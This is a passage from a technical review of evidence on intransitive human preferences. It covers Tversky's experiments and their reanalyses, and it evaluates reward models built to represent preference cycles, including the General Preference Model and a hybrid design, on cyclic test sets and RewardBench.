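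No mixture of consistent rankings can produce three win rates around a loop that add up to more than 200%. Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether Tversky's participants exceeded this limit by more than chance would explain. The participant described above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%, for a total of 215%. With 20 choices per pair, chance typically moves such a sum by about 17 points, so the 15-point excess could easily be due to chance. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit on at least one triple, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline.

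Tversky's significance tests were also flawed, because the standard distribution for his test statistic does not apply to inequality constraints like those of weak transitivity. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the analysis in 1985 and found that only one violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. They also counted 110 later studies that report that Tversky demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again favoured Tversky's conclusions, but it did not consider mixtures of rankings.

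Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose among updated versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for goods such as coffee and film rentals, making each comparison 20 times. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 18 broke the limit, but only two did so significantly, and chance alone would produce two or three. Both significant violations came from the same student.

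The test can miss real cycles. It detected 77% of simulated violations, but these came from anywhere outside the limit, so many were probably far more extreme than a mild cycle. Some cycles also stay within the limit, where the test cannot detect them.

The limit is also the wrong criterion for a scalar reward model, which needs choices to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues want to know whether people are rational, whereas a reward model has to predict what they choose. If the advisor were choosing among three responses, no scores could reproduce her majority choices, even though she is consistent on any given day.

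### Asking each question twice

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for Tversky's kind of intransitivity is weak, and notes that most of the cases tested by Regenwetter's group also satisfied weak transitivity. But he argues that win rates cannot settle the question, because they do not record which choices a person made together.

Suppose someone makes all three comparisons among A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 they prefer the reverse. Every round contains a cycle, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 66% of the time each, and the sum of 198% passes the test because it is below the 200% limit. A person who used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often would have almost the same win rates without a cycle in any round.

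Birnbaum also disputes the assumption that repeated choices are independent. In Regenwetter's experiment, 15 of the 18 students gave the same answers less often when the repetitions were further apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. Regenwetter's group contested this analysis, and Birnbaum rejected their objections.

His alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a session, which may or may not be transitive, and gets each comparison wrong with a probability that can differ between pairs. To estimate these error rates, the researcher asks each question twice in the same session, with other questions in between. If the error rate is e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a person who reverses 18% of answers has an error rate of 10%. The researcher then fits the model to whole patterns of answers to estimate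 how often each ranking and each cycle is the person's true preference.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used this approach in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, with 327 people and a version of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger. According to Birnbaum, the error rates were between 4% and 13%, and only about 1% of people were truly intransitive on the analysed triple.

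Most of the participants did not follow Tversky's rule either. When the chance of winning the larger prize was 5%, 95% of people preferred a gamble paying $4.25 or $3.25 to one paying $7.25 or $1.25. When the chance was 95%, only 7% did. Someone who compares gambles one attribute at a time should have ignored that chance, because it was the same for both gambles in a pair. Birnbaum suspects that some of Tversky's cycles were real but came from a visual illusion that made two slightly different discs look identical.

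Other gambles have produced better evidence of true cycles. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) used a design by Butler and Pogrebna in which each gamble has three equally likely outcomes. For example, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. A person who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle.

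Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 sets of gambles for which a theory predicted a preference cycle. In a reanalysis, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of the true preference patterns were the predicted cycle and 18% were the opposite one, so the theory does not explain most of the cycles. He then had 22 people make each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven of them showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences changed.

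Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) challenge the sceptics most directly. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, they use response times as well as choice frequencies to separate real preferences from noise. They conclude that a substantial share of the transitivity violations in two datasets are genuine, and that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can account for them.

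### Cycle rates in other experiments

The number of people classified as intransitive depends heavily on the method used. A brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues used Tversky-style gambles and its own index to classify 18 of 30 participants as intransitive. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the choices by comparing models of transitive preference with models that allow cycles. A transitive model fitted 14 participants best, a model that allows cycles fitted seven best, and the data for the other nine were inconclusive. Only six of the 18 participants originally classified as intransitive were among those seven.

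Their results are less favorable to scalar scores. The Bayes factors give strong evidence against weak transitivity for ten of the 30 participants, including some whom Brown and colleagues classify as transitive or inconclusive. This is a high rate for unscreened people, although the gambles were again of a kind that tends to produce cycles.

Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, tried to provoke cycles with choices about health. Option A was 15 more years of life with migraine one day a week. Option B was 20 years without migraine but with a 33% risk of immediate death, and option C was 30 years with migraine two days a week and a 13% risk of death. B is better than A on two of the three attributes, C is better than B on two, and A is better than C on two, so anyone who always picks the option that is better on more attributes will choose in a cycle.

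Only one of 98 students formed that cycle, and five formed the reverse. In a second set of options, two formed the predicted cycle and six formed the reverse. Counting both directions, about 6% of students formed a cycle in the first set and 8% in the second, and error rates of 7% to 9% would explain this. Schmidt and Stolpe had adjusted the options so that random errors would produce cycles in both directions about equally often, and neither set showed a significant difference between the directions.

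Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, asked 250 students to compare reasons for studying, such as interest in the subject, getting a diploma and meeting friends. On average, 5% of each student's triples were cyclic. About 60% of the students had no cycles, but one had cycles in 44% of triples. Another 94 students could also answer "equally important". Their average violation rate was 4%, even though ties create many more ways to break transitivity. Tyumeneva and Vergeles cite an earlier study in which people broke transitivity 4% of the time when judging height and weight, which do have a true order.

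Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) report in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* that healthy volunteers formed cycles on 2.75% of triples when choosing between candy bars, but on only 0.14% when picking the larger of two numbers. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, formed cycles on 6.07% of candy bar triples. Slow choices were more likely to be part of a cycle, as expected if cycles come from hard decisions. Cycles were also more common when the three choices were further apart in time.

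The table lists these rates in order. The rates for gambles come from adding up the cyclic triples that Regenwetter and colleagues counted for each student.

| What people compared | People | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 30 healthy volunteers | 0.1% |
| Gambles for goods | 18 students | 2.7% |
| Candy bars | 30 healthy volunteers | 2.8% |
| Reasons for studying, no ties allowed | 250 students | 5% |
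| Health states built to provoke cycles | 98 students | 6% and 8% |
| Tversky's gambles with updated prizes | 18 students | 11% |
| Gambles with equal expected value | 18 students | 12% |
| College applicants, majority of three choices | 15 selected students | 31% |

Random errors could explain most of these rates without cyclic preferences. An error rate of 13% gives a cycle rate of 11%, and Birnbaum estimated error rates of up to 13% for similar gambles. The cycle rate for the applicants is the exception. It is higher than coin flips would produce, which is very unlikely to result from independent random errors around a single ranking. LLM judges, which form cycles on 0.3% to 4% of triples in most studies, seem about as consistent as people choosing between candy bars, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

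### Cycles in one person and cycles in a group

All the rates in the table are for individuals, but reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many annotators. Cycles in individual choices don't reliably predict cycles in pooled choices. A group of consistent people can have a cyclic majority, as with the friends who disagreed about pizza, curry and sushi. A group can also have no majority cycle even though each member's preferences are cyclic. If half the members prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half prefer the reverse, the group splits evenly on every pair.

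Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier experiments. Twelve broke the 200% limit, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. Mixtures of consistent people could therefore account for nearly all the data. The individuals may still have been inconsistent, and the majority preferences may still have contained cycles, since a Condorcet cycle stays within the limit.

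Researchers can separate individual preferences from group preferences by having each person compare every pair. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) showed each participant all 21 pairs from a set of seven images and asked which image in each pair evoked more positive feelings. The researchers propose two measures of the group ranking, one for how many intransitive choices it involves and one for how well it agrees with individuals' choices.

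### Repeat judgements of text written by language models

People choose less consistently between chatbot responses than between candy bars. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the user and the other did not. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

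Birnbaum's formula estimates an annotator's error rate from how often they reverse themselves when judging the same pair twice. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, a reversal rate of 32% means that 2e(1 − e) = 0.32, so the error rate e is 0.2. An annotator with this error rate has an e(1 − e), or 16%, chance of forming a cycle on three responses, even if they have a consistent ranking in mind. Under these assumptions, the expected cycle rate is half the reversal rate.

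The 16% is a rough figure, and there are reasons to think it too high:

- Participants could also answer "about the same", and a repeat with that answer apparently counts as a disagreement. If eight of the 24 disagreements were of this kind and we leave them out, agreement rises to 76% and the expected cycle rate falls to 12%.
- Some people may have changed their minds over the three days. The true-and-error model treats this as a change in preference, and estimates errors only from repeats within a session.
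- People make fewer errors on easy pairs. In the previous section's Bradley-Terry example, a 20% error rate between neighbouring responses led to cycles on only about 7.5% of triples.

On the other hand, the researchers used an LLM to select pairs of answers with substantial differences, and a random pair might be harder to judge. Agreement was 74% when the participant originally called one answer much better and 59% when they called it slightly better, which implies cycle rates of 13% and 21%. The sample is also small, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 57% to 79% for the overall agreement, or 11% to 21% for the cycle rate.

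Even the lower estimates are well above the rates for LLM judges. If annotators formed cycles on 10% of triples of chatbot responses, this would not be evidence that their preferences are cyclic, because errors alone could produce that many. A judge trained to imitate the annotators could form far fewer cycles just by averaging out their errors.

### Human votes between chatbots

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) applied Kendall's test of consistency in paired comparisons to two collections of human votes comparing chatbots. One, from Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 votes on 57 models, and the other, called SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models. They report that any inconsistencies were statistically insignificant. In its classical form, the test compares the number of cyclic triples with the number expected from random voting, so data can pass it and still contain a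 few real cycles.

Daynauth and colleagues also report that Bradley-Terry "preserves transitivity" on 77% of triples in the Arena data and 57% in SLAM. These figures measure how often the final ranking keeps three models in the order that the majority votes imply. A ranking can fail to do this without any cycle in the votes, as the five-labeler example in the section on scalar scores showed, so the figures are not evidence that people's votes are often cyclic.

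Votes between chatbots are also the wrong unit for studying reward models, because they compare chatbots across many users and prompts rather than responses to a single prompt. Suppose code, letters and travel advice each make up a third of the prompts, and chatbots A, B and C rank in the order ABC on code, BCA on letters and CAB on travel. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a Condorcet cycle, although the responses to every prompt have a clear order. Pooling votes can also cancel out cycles among responses to individual prompts.

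### Why one pair per prompt cannot reveal a cycle

The memory study has one pair of responses per question, as many preference datasets do. Such data can never contradict scalar scores, because a contradiction requires a loop of comparisons and these data have none. If each response appears in only one comparison, we can match every verdict by giving each winner a score of 1 and each loser a score of 0. If several annotators judge the same pair and 70% prefer the first response, a score difference of about 0.85 reproduces that rate under Bradley-Terry.

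Collecting more prompts does not add loops. Researchers could try to combine prompts by describing responses with shared attributes, such as accuracy and length, and checking whether people trade these off inconsistently. But this assumes that people weigh the attributes the same way for every prompt. Someone may reasonably want a short answer to a factual question and a long answer to a medical one, and these choices could look like a cycle when pooled.

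Datasets in which annotators rank or rate several responses at once cover every pair of those responses, but they cannot reveal cycles in an annotator's preferences, because a ranking or set of ratings cannot contain one. If different annotators judge different pairs for the same prompt, a cycle could be an error, a real cycle in someone's preferences, or a Condorcet cycle, which can arise from combining the judgments of people whose individual preferences have no cycles. Researchers cannot tell which it is from the verdicts alone.

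A direct test would have the same person compare every pair among three or more responses to one prompt, at least once in each order. This takes at least six judgements for three responses and 12 for four. Tversky's 20 repetitions would take 60 judgements for three responses, which is a lot of reading for one person. Birnbaum and Gutierrez's design spreads the work over many people instead. With 327 annotators giving six judgements each, it would need about 2,000 judgements for a single prompt, roughly twice as many as the whole memory study collected.

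Repeated comparisons are also harder to disguise with text than with gambles. Gambles look alike, so placing a few unrelated ones between repeats can keep people from recognising a pair. An annotator who has read a long answer is more likely to remember it and may repeat the earlier verdict without judging again. The estimated error rate would then be too low, and cycles caused by a single mistake would look like real preferences.

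## Preference models designed to represent cycles

Several reward models can represent preference cycles, whether or not people's preferences about text contain them. The simplest process two responses together, as an LLM judge does. Two newer designs, the General Preference Model and the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, process one response at a time, as a scalar reward model does, but assign it several numbers instead of one.

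| Design | What the model reads in one run | Runs for 16 responses | Can swapping the responses change the verdict? | Can it represent a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One response | 16 | No | No |
| PairRM, PairPM | Two responses | 120, or 240 in both orders | Yes | Yes |
| General Preference Model | One response | 16 | No | Yes |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model | One response | 16 | No | Yes |

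### Models that read both responses together

*LLM-Blender* (2023) introduced the ranker behind PairRM. The system collects answers to a prompt from several language models, ranks them and merges the top three into a new answer. Its ranker, a network with 400 million parameters, takes the prompt and two answers together as input and gives each answer a score that applies only to that pair. The difference between the scores is the ranker's confidence that the first answer is better.

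The paper argues for comparing answers in pairs because answers from good language models may differ by only a few words, and a model reading one answer at a time can miss differences that matter. Representing cycles was not the goal, and the training labels could not contain them, because each label came from an automatic measure that gives every answer a single score for how closely it matches a reference answer. Any cycle this ranker produces therefore departs from its training labels.

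The version of PairPM in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) is a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. A template labels the two responses A and B, and the model learns to output the letter of the better one. If it gives A a probability of 60% and B 20%, its preference for response A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

Both models run each comparison separately, so they can represent any pattern of verdicts but can also change a verdict when the responses are swapped. Averaging the log-odds over both orders prevents this but doubles the number of runs.

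Choosing the best answer still requires a rule for combining the pairwise verdicts, and *LLM-Blender* tests three. The default rule, which worked best, adds up the model's confidence in each answer against every rival, with each pair shown in both orders. If we treat the confidences as log-odds, this total ranks the answers as HodgeRank does, using the part of the pairwise table that individual scores can explain and discarding the cyclic part. Another rule counts wins, which leaves the three answers in a 3-cycle tied.

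The rule that needs the fewest comparisons, N − 1 for N responses, shuffles the responses, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next response in line. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same procedure to choose the best of N responses with a pairwise model. It always finds a Condorcet winner if there is one, because that response wins every comparison it enters. But if three responses form a cycle, the last in line always wins, because the winner of the first comparison has beaten one of the other two and so must lose to the third. The choice then depends entirely on the shuffle.

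*RLHF Workflow* trained both a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model, but used the Bradley-Terry model to rank responses because the computation it needs grows only linearly with the number of responses.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to represent cycles at the cost of a scalar model. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and an extra output layer produces a vector, which is a list of 2k numbers. We can treat this list as k pairs, each of which is a point in a plane. With a single plane, response A has the pair (a₁, a₂), response B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds of A over B are

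s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the result, so the verdict cannot depend on the order of presentation. A response compared with itself gets log-odds of zero, or a 50% chance. In matrix form, the model multiplies A's vector by a fixed matrix that turns it through 90 degrees, and then takes the inner product with B's vector. Zhang and colleagues prove that any matrix that changes sign in this way and preserves the length of vectors is a rotated version of this one, so fixing it loses no generality. (They print the formula with the opposite sign in some places, which only reverses the direction in which responses beat each other.)

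With several planes, the log-odds are a weighted sum:

s(A over B) = λ₁(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) + λ₂(a₃b₄ − a₄b₃) + …

A second output layer computes the non-negative weights λ from the prompt alone, so the model can emphasise one plane for a coding question and another for a poem. The weights also set the scale of the log-odds, because Zhang and colleagues rescale every response vector to length 1. If every weight were 1, the log-odds could never exceed 1, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%. Larger weights raise this limit, and training also divides the log-odds by 0.1, making them ten times as large.

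For 16 responses, the language model runs 16 times. There are still 120 pairs, but each takes only a few multiplications.

Bradley-Terry is a special case. If each response has the pair (r, 1), where r is its score, the formula becomes r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), which is r(A) − r(B). But these pairs do not have length 1, so a trained model with one plane can only approximate Bradley-Terry. For example, suppose three responses lie at angles of 0, 10 and 20 degrees on a circle, with a weight of 10. The log-odds are 1.74 between neighbours and 3.42 between the outer two, where Bradley-Terry requires 3.47. Adding a second plane makes the match exact for any limited range of scores. Each response gets a pair (u, 0) in that plane, which adds nothing to the log-odds, with u chosen to bring the vector's length to 1.

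Zhang and colleagues also prove that the model can reproduce any table of log-odds if it has enough planes. Their simplest construction uses one plane per response. In response C's plane, every other response gets the pair (half its log-odds against C, 0), and C gets (0, 1). When the model compares A with B, A's plane and B's plane each contribute half of the correct log-odds, and the other planes contribute nothing. Another construction needs only half as many planes as responses, so eight planes are enough for 16 responses. The largest model they trained has four planes, which is enough for any table of eight responses if the vectors may have any length.

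This theorem shows that suitable vectors exist for a given set of responses, but not that training will find them. It also applies to one finite set at a time. A model with four planes cannot reproduce every possible table for the unlimited number of responses a language model could write to a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes may come to represent different aspects of quality, such as helpfulness or style. Training doesn't assign them these roles, because the labels record only which response won. If two planes have equal weights, we can also mix their coordinates in a way that leaves all the log-odds unchanged, so an individual plane need not have a fixed meaning.

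### Why one plane cannot hold a cycle and its winner

Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce a preference cycle:

| Response | Angle | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The log-odds of A over B are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The log-odds of B over C and of C over A are also 0.87, so with a weight of 1 each response beats the next with a probability of 70%. In general, the log-odds in one plane are the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle from the first response to the second, measured anticlockwise. A response is therefore more likely than not to beat any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

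Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than all three. For example, A, B and C might be wrong answers with different faults, and D the correct answer. No vector in this plane can represent D. The vectors for A, B and C add up to (0, 0), and D's log-odds against the three add up to its log-odds against that sum, which are zero. So if D beats one of them, it must lose to another.

The same holds for cycles of any length. The responses that D beats all lie within half a turn ahead of it. Each of them beats the others further ahead, so they have a consistent order and cannot form a cycle.

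We can represent D by adding a second plane. We give A, B and C the same pair in that plane, (0, 1), which leaves the log-odds among them unchanged. We give D the pair (0, 0) in the first plane and (1, 0) in the second, so it has log-odds of 1 against each of the others. Rescaling all four vectors to length 1 makes the log-odds smaller but does not change any preference.

Huang and colleagues prove that the General Preference Model needs at least two planes to represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. In the same theorem, they claim that for any number of planes, there is a cycle for which the model cannot represent such a winner. The proof of this second claim fails because it shows this for only one set of vectors, with the same evenly spaced arrangement in every plane, and other vectors can represent the same cycle. Their own proof for two planes gives vectors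 that allow a winner over a cycle of any length.

A narrower claim is true. Suppose five responses are arranged in a circle, where each beats the next two and loses to the other two, always with log-odds of 1. A model with two planes can reproduce these preferences exactly, but only with vectors that add up to zero, so it cannot also represent a sixth response that beats all five. Each extra plane adds two to the number of responses needed for such an example. With four planes, the problem would first arise with nine responses in a circle, which seems unlikely in practice.

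### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

Huang and colleagues' solution is to add a scalar reward to the General Preference Model's formula:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + C(A, B).

Here C(A, B) is the log-odds that the General Preference Model would compute from the two vectors. One language model has three output layers. The first gives the reward, the second gives the vector, and the third uses the prompt to compute weights that can increase or reduce the vector term for different kinds of question. Two fixed settings control the overall balance between the reward and the vector term.

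In the example, A, B and C can keep their vectors and have a reward of 0, while D has a reward of 2. D then beats all three with any vector, because the vector term can't exceed 1 in either direction if the weight is 1. If D has the same vector as A, its log-odds are 2 against A, 2.87 against B and 1.13 against C, which are win rates of 88%, 95% and 76%. A, B and C still form a cycle. In general, a response with a large enough lead in reward beats every member of a cycle, whatever their vectors are.

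To keep training stable, the model rescales each vector to length 1, which bounds the vector term for a given prompt, and clips each reward to the range from −δ to δ. Clipping weakens the guarantee about D because one response's reward can then exceed another's by at most 2δ. The guarantee holds only if 2δ, after the balance settings are applied, is larger than the vector term's maximum, but the only stated constraint on the prompt weights is that they can't be negative. Clipping also gives the same reward to any two responses that score above δ, so the model's preference between them depends only on the vector term.

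Adding the reward is equivalent to giving the General Preference Model one extra plane in which the second number is the same for every response, since (r, 1) reproduces Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues note this equivalence and describe the reward as a shortcut for representing dominant responses. They therefore favor the hybrid model because it learns more easily. In a synthetic test with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, the General Preference Model with one plane failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts. With two planes, it could learn both the dominant response and the cycle, but more slowly than the hybrid model.

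### What the "cyclic" output contains

Huang and colleagues call the reward the transitive part of a preference and the vector term the cyclic part. They justify this by noting that a table splits uniquely into scores and a cyclic component (see the section on scalar scores). In that split, a response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, so a purely cyclic term must give every response an average of zero. The vector term does this if the vectors average to zero, as A, B and C do.

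Huang and colleagues assume that the vectors, which have length 1, are spread evenly in all directions and therefore average to zero. But nothing in the training enforces this, and in one of their models, built on the small language model Gemma-2B, they measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51). This average vector has length 0.53, where 0 means that the vectors balance out and 1 means that they all point the same way.

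The effect on the vector term follows from a short calculation. If m is the average vector, then

C(A, B) = C(A, m) − C(B, m) + C(A − m, B − m).

C(A, m) and C(B, m) are single numbers for responses A and B, so their difference is an ordinary Bradley-Terry term. The vector term therefore contains a second, hidden reward, and only C(A − m, B − m) is cyclic.

Suppose three responses have vectors at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The log-odds are 0.64 for the first over the second, 0.64 for the second over the third, and 0.98 for the first over the third. The model would classify all of this as cyclic, but the preferences are transitive, and giving each response a single score accounts for 98% of the sum of squares of the log-odds. The vectors in the Gemma-based model are more spread out. For any set of unit vectors in one plane whose average has length 0.53, such scores account for at least 28% of the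 vector term's sum of squares.

The true share could be higher, because the model only compares responses to the same prompt. The vectors might cluster in one direction for one prompt and in the opposite direction for another. The clusters would then cancel in the overall average, even though the vector term acts mostly as a reward on both prompts. Training data with a single pair per prompt can't correct this, because scores alone can fit such data.

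The model's predictions don't depend on how we label its outputs. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector term may capture some transitive signal, so a large "cyclic" output is not evidence that the preferences are cyclic. The labels also matter for the training algorithm they published with the model, which weights the two outputs differently at different stages. If the vector term contains part of the ranking, the algorithm reduces the weight of that part too.

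Researchers can still measure the real cyclic component in a trained model by computing the log-odds for every pair of responses to a prompt and adding them up around each loop of three. The rewards cancel in this sum, as does the reward hidden in the vector term, leaving only the cyclic component.

### Older models with the same structure

Statisticians and game researchers used nearly the same formulas before anyone applied them to language models. In the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims published in 2016, each player has two vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. A's log-odds of beating B are the dot product of A's blade and B's chest, minus the dot product of B's blade and A's chest. If a₁ is the blade and a₂ is the chest, this is the General Preference Model's formula with equal weights.

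*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li et al., 2017) describes a second version of blade-chest that uses distances. A does well if its blade is close to B's chest and B's blade is far from A's chest. Expanding the squared distances gives twice the first formula, plus a term that depends only on A, minus the same term for B. This version therefore already combines a scalar strength with a cyclic term, as the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model does.

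Duan and colleagues generalise both versions by learning the matrix that combines the two players' vectors and using a second matrix to compute each player's strength from the same vector. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues used to predict the cycle among Go programs, is even closer to the hybrid model because it gives each player a separate rating and adds a vector term of the same form.

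All these models learn a vector for each player from that player's match records, so they can't predict anything about a new player. A reward model has to judge responses that no one has compared before. The General Preference Model and its successor solve this by using a language model to compute the vector from the text.

Duan and colleagues also show why prediction accuracy is a weak test of models that allow cycles. In their example, five players play 96 games across eight match-ups. A transitive model picks the wrong favourite in two match-ups, while a model that allows cycles picks the right one in all eight. Yet accuracy on individual games is only slightly higher for the second model, at 66.7% against 64.6%, because those two match-ups account for six games and the favourites win four of them.

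More recent statistical work aims to measure cycles as well as predict results. The Bayesian intransitive Bradley-Terry model of Okahara and colleagues has a score part and a cyclic part, like the hybrid model, but constrains the parameters so that the two parts can't overlap. It initially assumes that most of the cyclic part is close to zero, and departs from this only where the data provide enough evidence. The hybrid model can reduce its vector term to zero for a given prompt, but its loss function does not favour doing so. Okahara and colleagues' model also reports the uncertainty of each part and the probability that the items satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. They tested it on dominance contests between animals. Like the models of players, it needs repeated comparisons of a fixed set of items.

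Even a clean cyclic part does not determine which responses cause it. Singh and Davidov describe the cyclic part as a sum of simple 3-cycles and search for the smallest set that explains the data. With four or more items, different sets can give exactly the same log-odds. For example, a cycle among B, C and D equals a combination of three cycles that all pass through A. Singh and Davidov assume that the smallest set is the true one, but acknowledge that the data generally can't confirm this.

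## Accuracy of cycle-capable and scalar reward models compared

Reward models that can represent cycles easily beat scalar models on test sets built from cycles. On ordinary benchmarks they are usually a point or two more accurate than a comparable scalar model, and sometimes no better. The labels in those benchmarks contain no cycles, so the gains are poor evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

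### Test sets built out of cycles

Zhang and colleagues made four test sets from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated several responses to each prompt for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a preference cycle when the criterion changes from one pair to the next. The ratings below are for three answers to a question about an arts center in Mississippi.

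| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. Each test set leaves out one of the four criteria and has 216 to 363 instances.

The cycle comes entirely from the rule for choosing the criterion. Adding up the ratings gives the ranking C, A, B. Zhang and colleagues argue that this example is cyclic even if the criteria stay the same, because some evaluators might prefer B to C while others prefer C to A. But they report no votes from such evaluators, and C has a higher rating than B on three of the four criteria.

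The General Preference Model, built on the small language model Gemma-2B, got 100% of the pairs right in all four sets. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar model can get at most 67% on a cycle, because its scores put A, B and C in a single order and no order matches more than two of the three verdicts. Three of the six possible orders match two verdicts and the other three match one, so a random order gets 50% on average. If the sets contain all three pairs of each cycle, a score of 62% means that the scalar model found one of the best orders for about 85% of the cycles. It did better than guessing on three of the four sets, although Zhang and colleagues write that scalar models do no better than guessing on these data.

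The 100% accuracy is also weak evidence that the model can predict new preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured it "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs", after 50 passes through a few hundred instances, and don't explain how the pairs differed. Suppose the model was trained on A over B and B over C, then tested on C against A. The two training pairs fit best when B's vector is a quarter turn from A's, and C's is a quarter turn from B's. A and C then point in opposite directions, and their log-odds are zero. Training on two comparisons from a cycle therefore doesn't lead the model to predict the third. A perfect score on unseen pairs would mean that a small model had learned from other prompts exactly when the criterion switches. More likely, the model had memorized the comparisons in some form.

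Huang and colleagues used UltraFeedback to build harder sets, in which a fourth response beats the three members of a cycle on every selected criterion. Three of the six pairs in each set include this dominant response, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75%, the expected score of a model that ranks the dominant response first and guesses on the cycle, and then towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. Huang and colleagues compared only their hybrid model and the General Preference Model on these sets. A scalar model could reach 83% by getting five of the six pairs right. As with the pure cycles, the test shows that a model can store a pattern that researchers put into the data.

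### RewardBench

RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained scalar models and General Preference Models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. With Gemma-2B, the scalar model averaged 74.9% and the General Preference Model averaged 82.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 90.6% and 91.9%.

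Huang and colleagues later trained the same kinds of model on the Skywork data and got a much smaller gain with Gemma. The table gives average scores in percent. A plane is one pair of numbers in a response's vector, and the hybrid model has a scalar reward as well as planes.

| Benchmark and source | Base model | Scalar | General Preference Model, one plane | General Preference Model, two planes | Hybrid, one plane | Hybrid, two planes |
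|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | not tested | not tested |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 82.20 | 81.78 |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | not tested | not tested |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.84 | 91.99 |
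| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 | 57.63 | 57.12 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | 70.95 | 70.67 |

The two papers report nearly the same scores for the General Preference Model, but the scalar baseline for Gemma scored almost five points higher in the replication. Most of the difference is in the chat category, where the scalar model got 67% in the first paper and 82% in the second. In the replication, the General Preference Model's advantage over the scalar model with Gemma shrinks to 1.2 points.

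One possible reason is the training loss. Huang and colleagues divided the log-odds by 0.1 for every model, including the scalar one. Zhang and colleagues describe this step for the General Preference Model, but the scalar loss they print for their cyclic test sets does not include it. If they also left it out on RewardBench, part of the 7.4-point difference they report comes from tuning.

With Llama, the two baselines score within 0.1 points of each other, and the gain is between 0.6 and 1.3 points. The gain also depends on design choices. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 versions of the model on Llama, with one to four planes, with and without the prompt-dependent weights, and with and without rescaling the vectors to length 1. The scores range from 90.2% to 91.9% and average 91.0%, about half a point above the scalar model. Three of the 16 versions score below the scalar model. The reported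 gain of 1.3 points comes from the best version, which was chosen by its score on the benchmark itself.

### RewardBench 2

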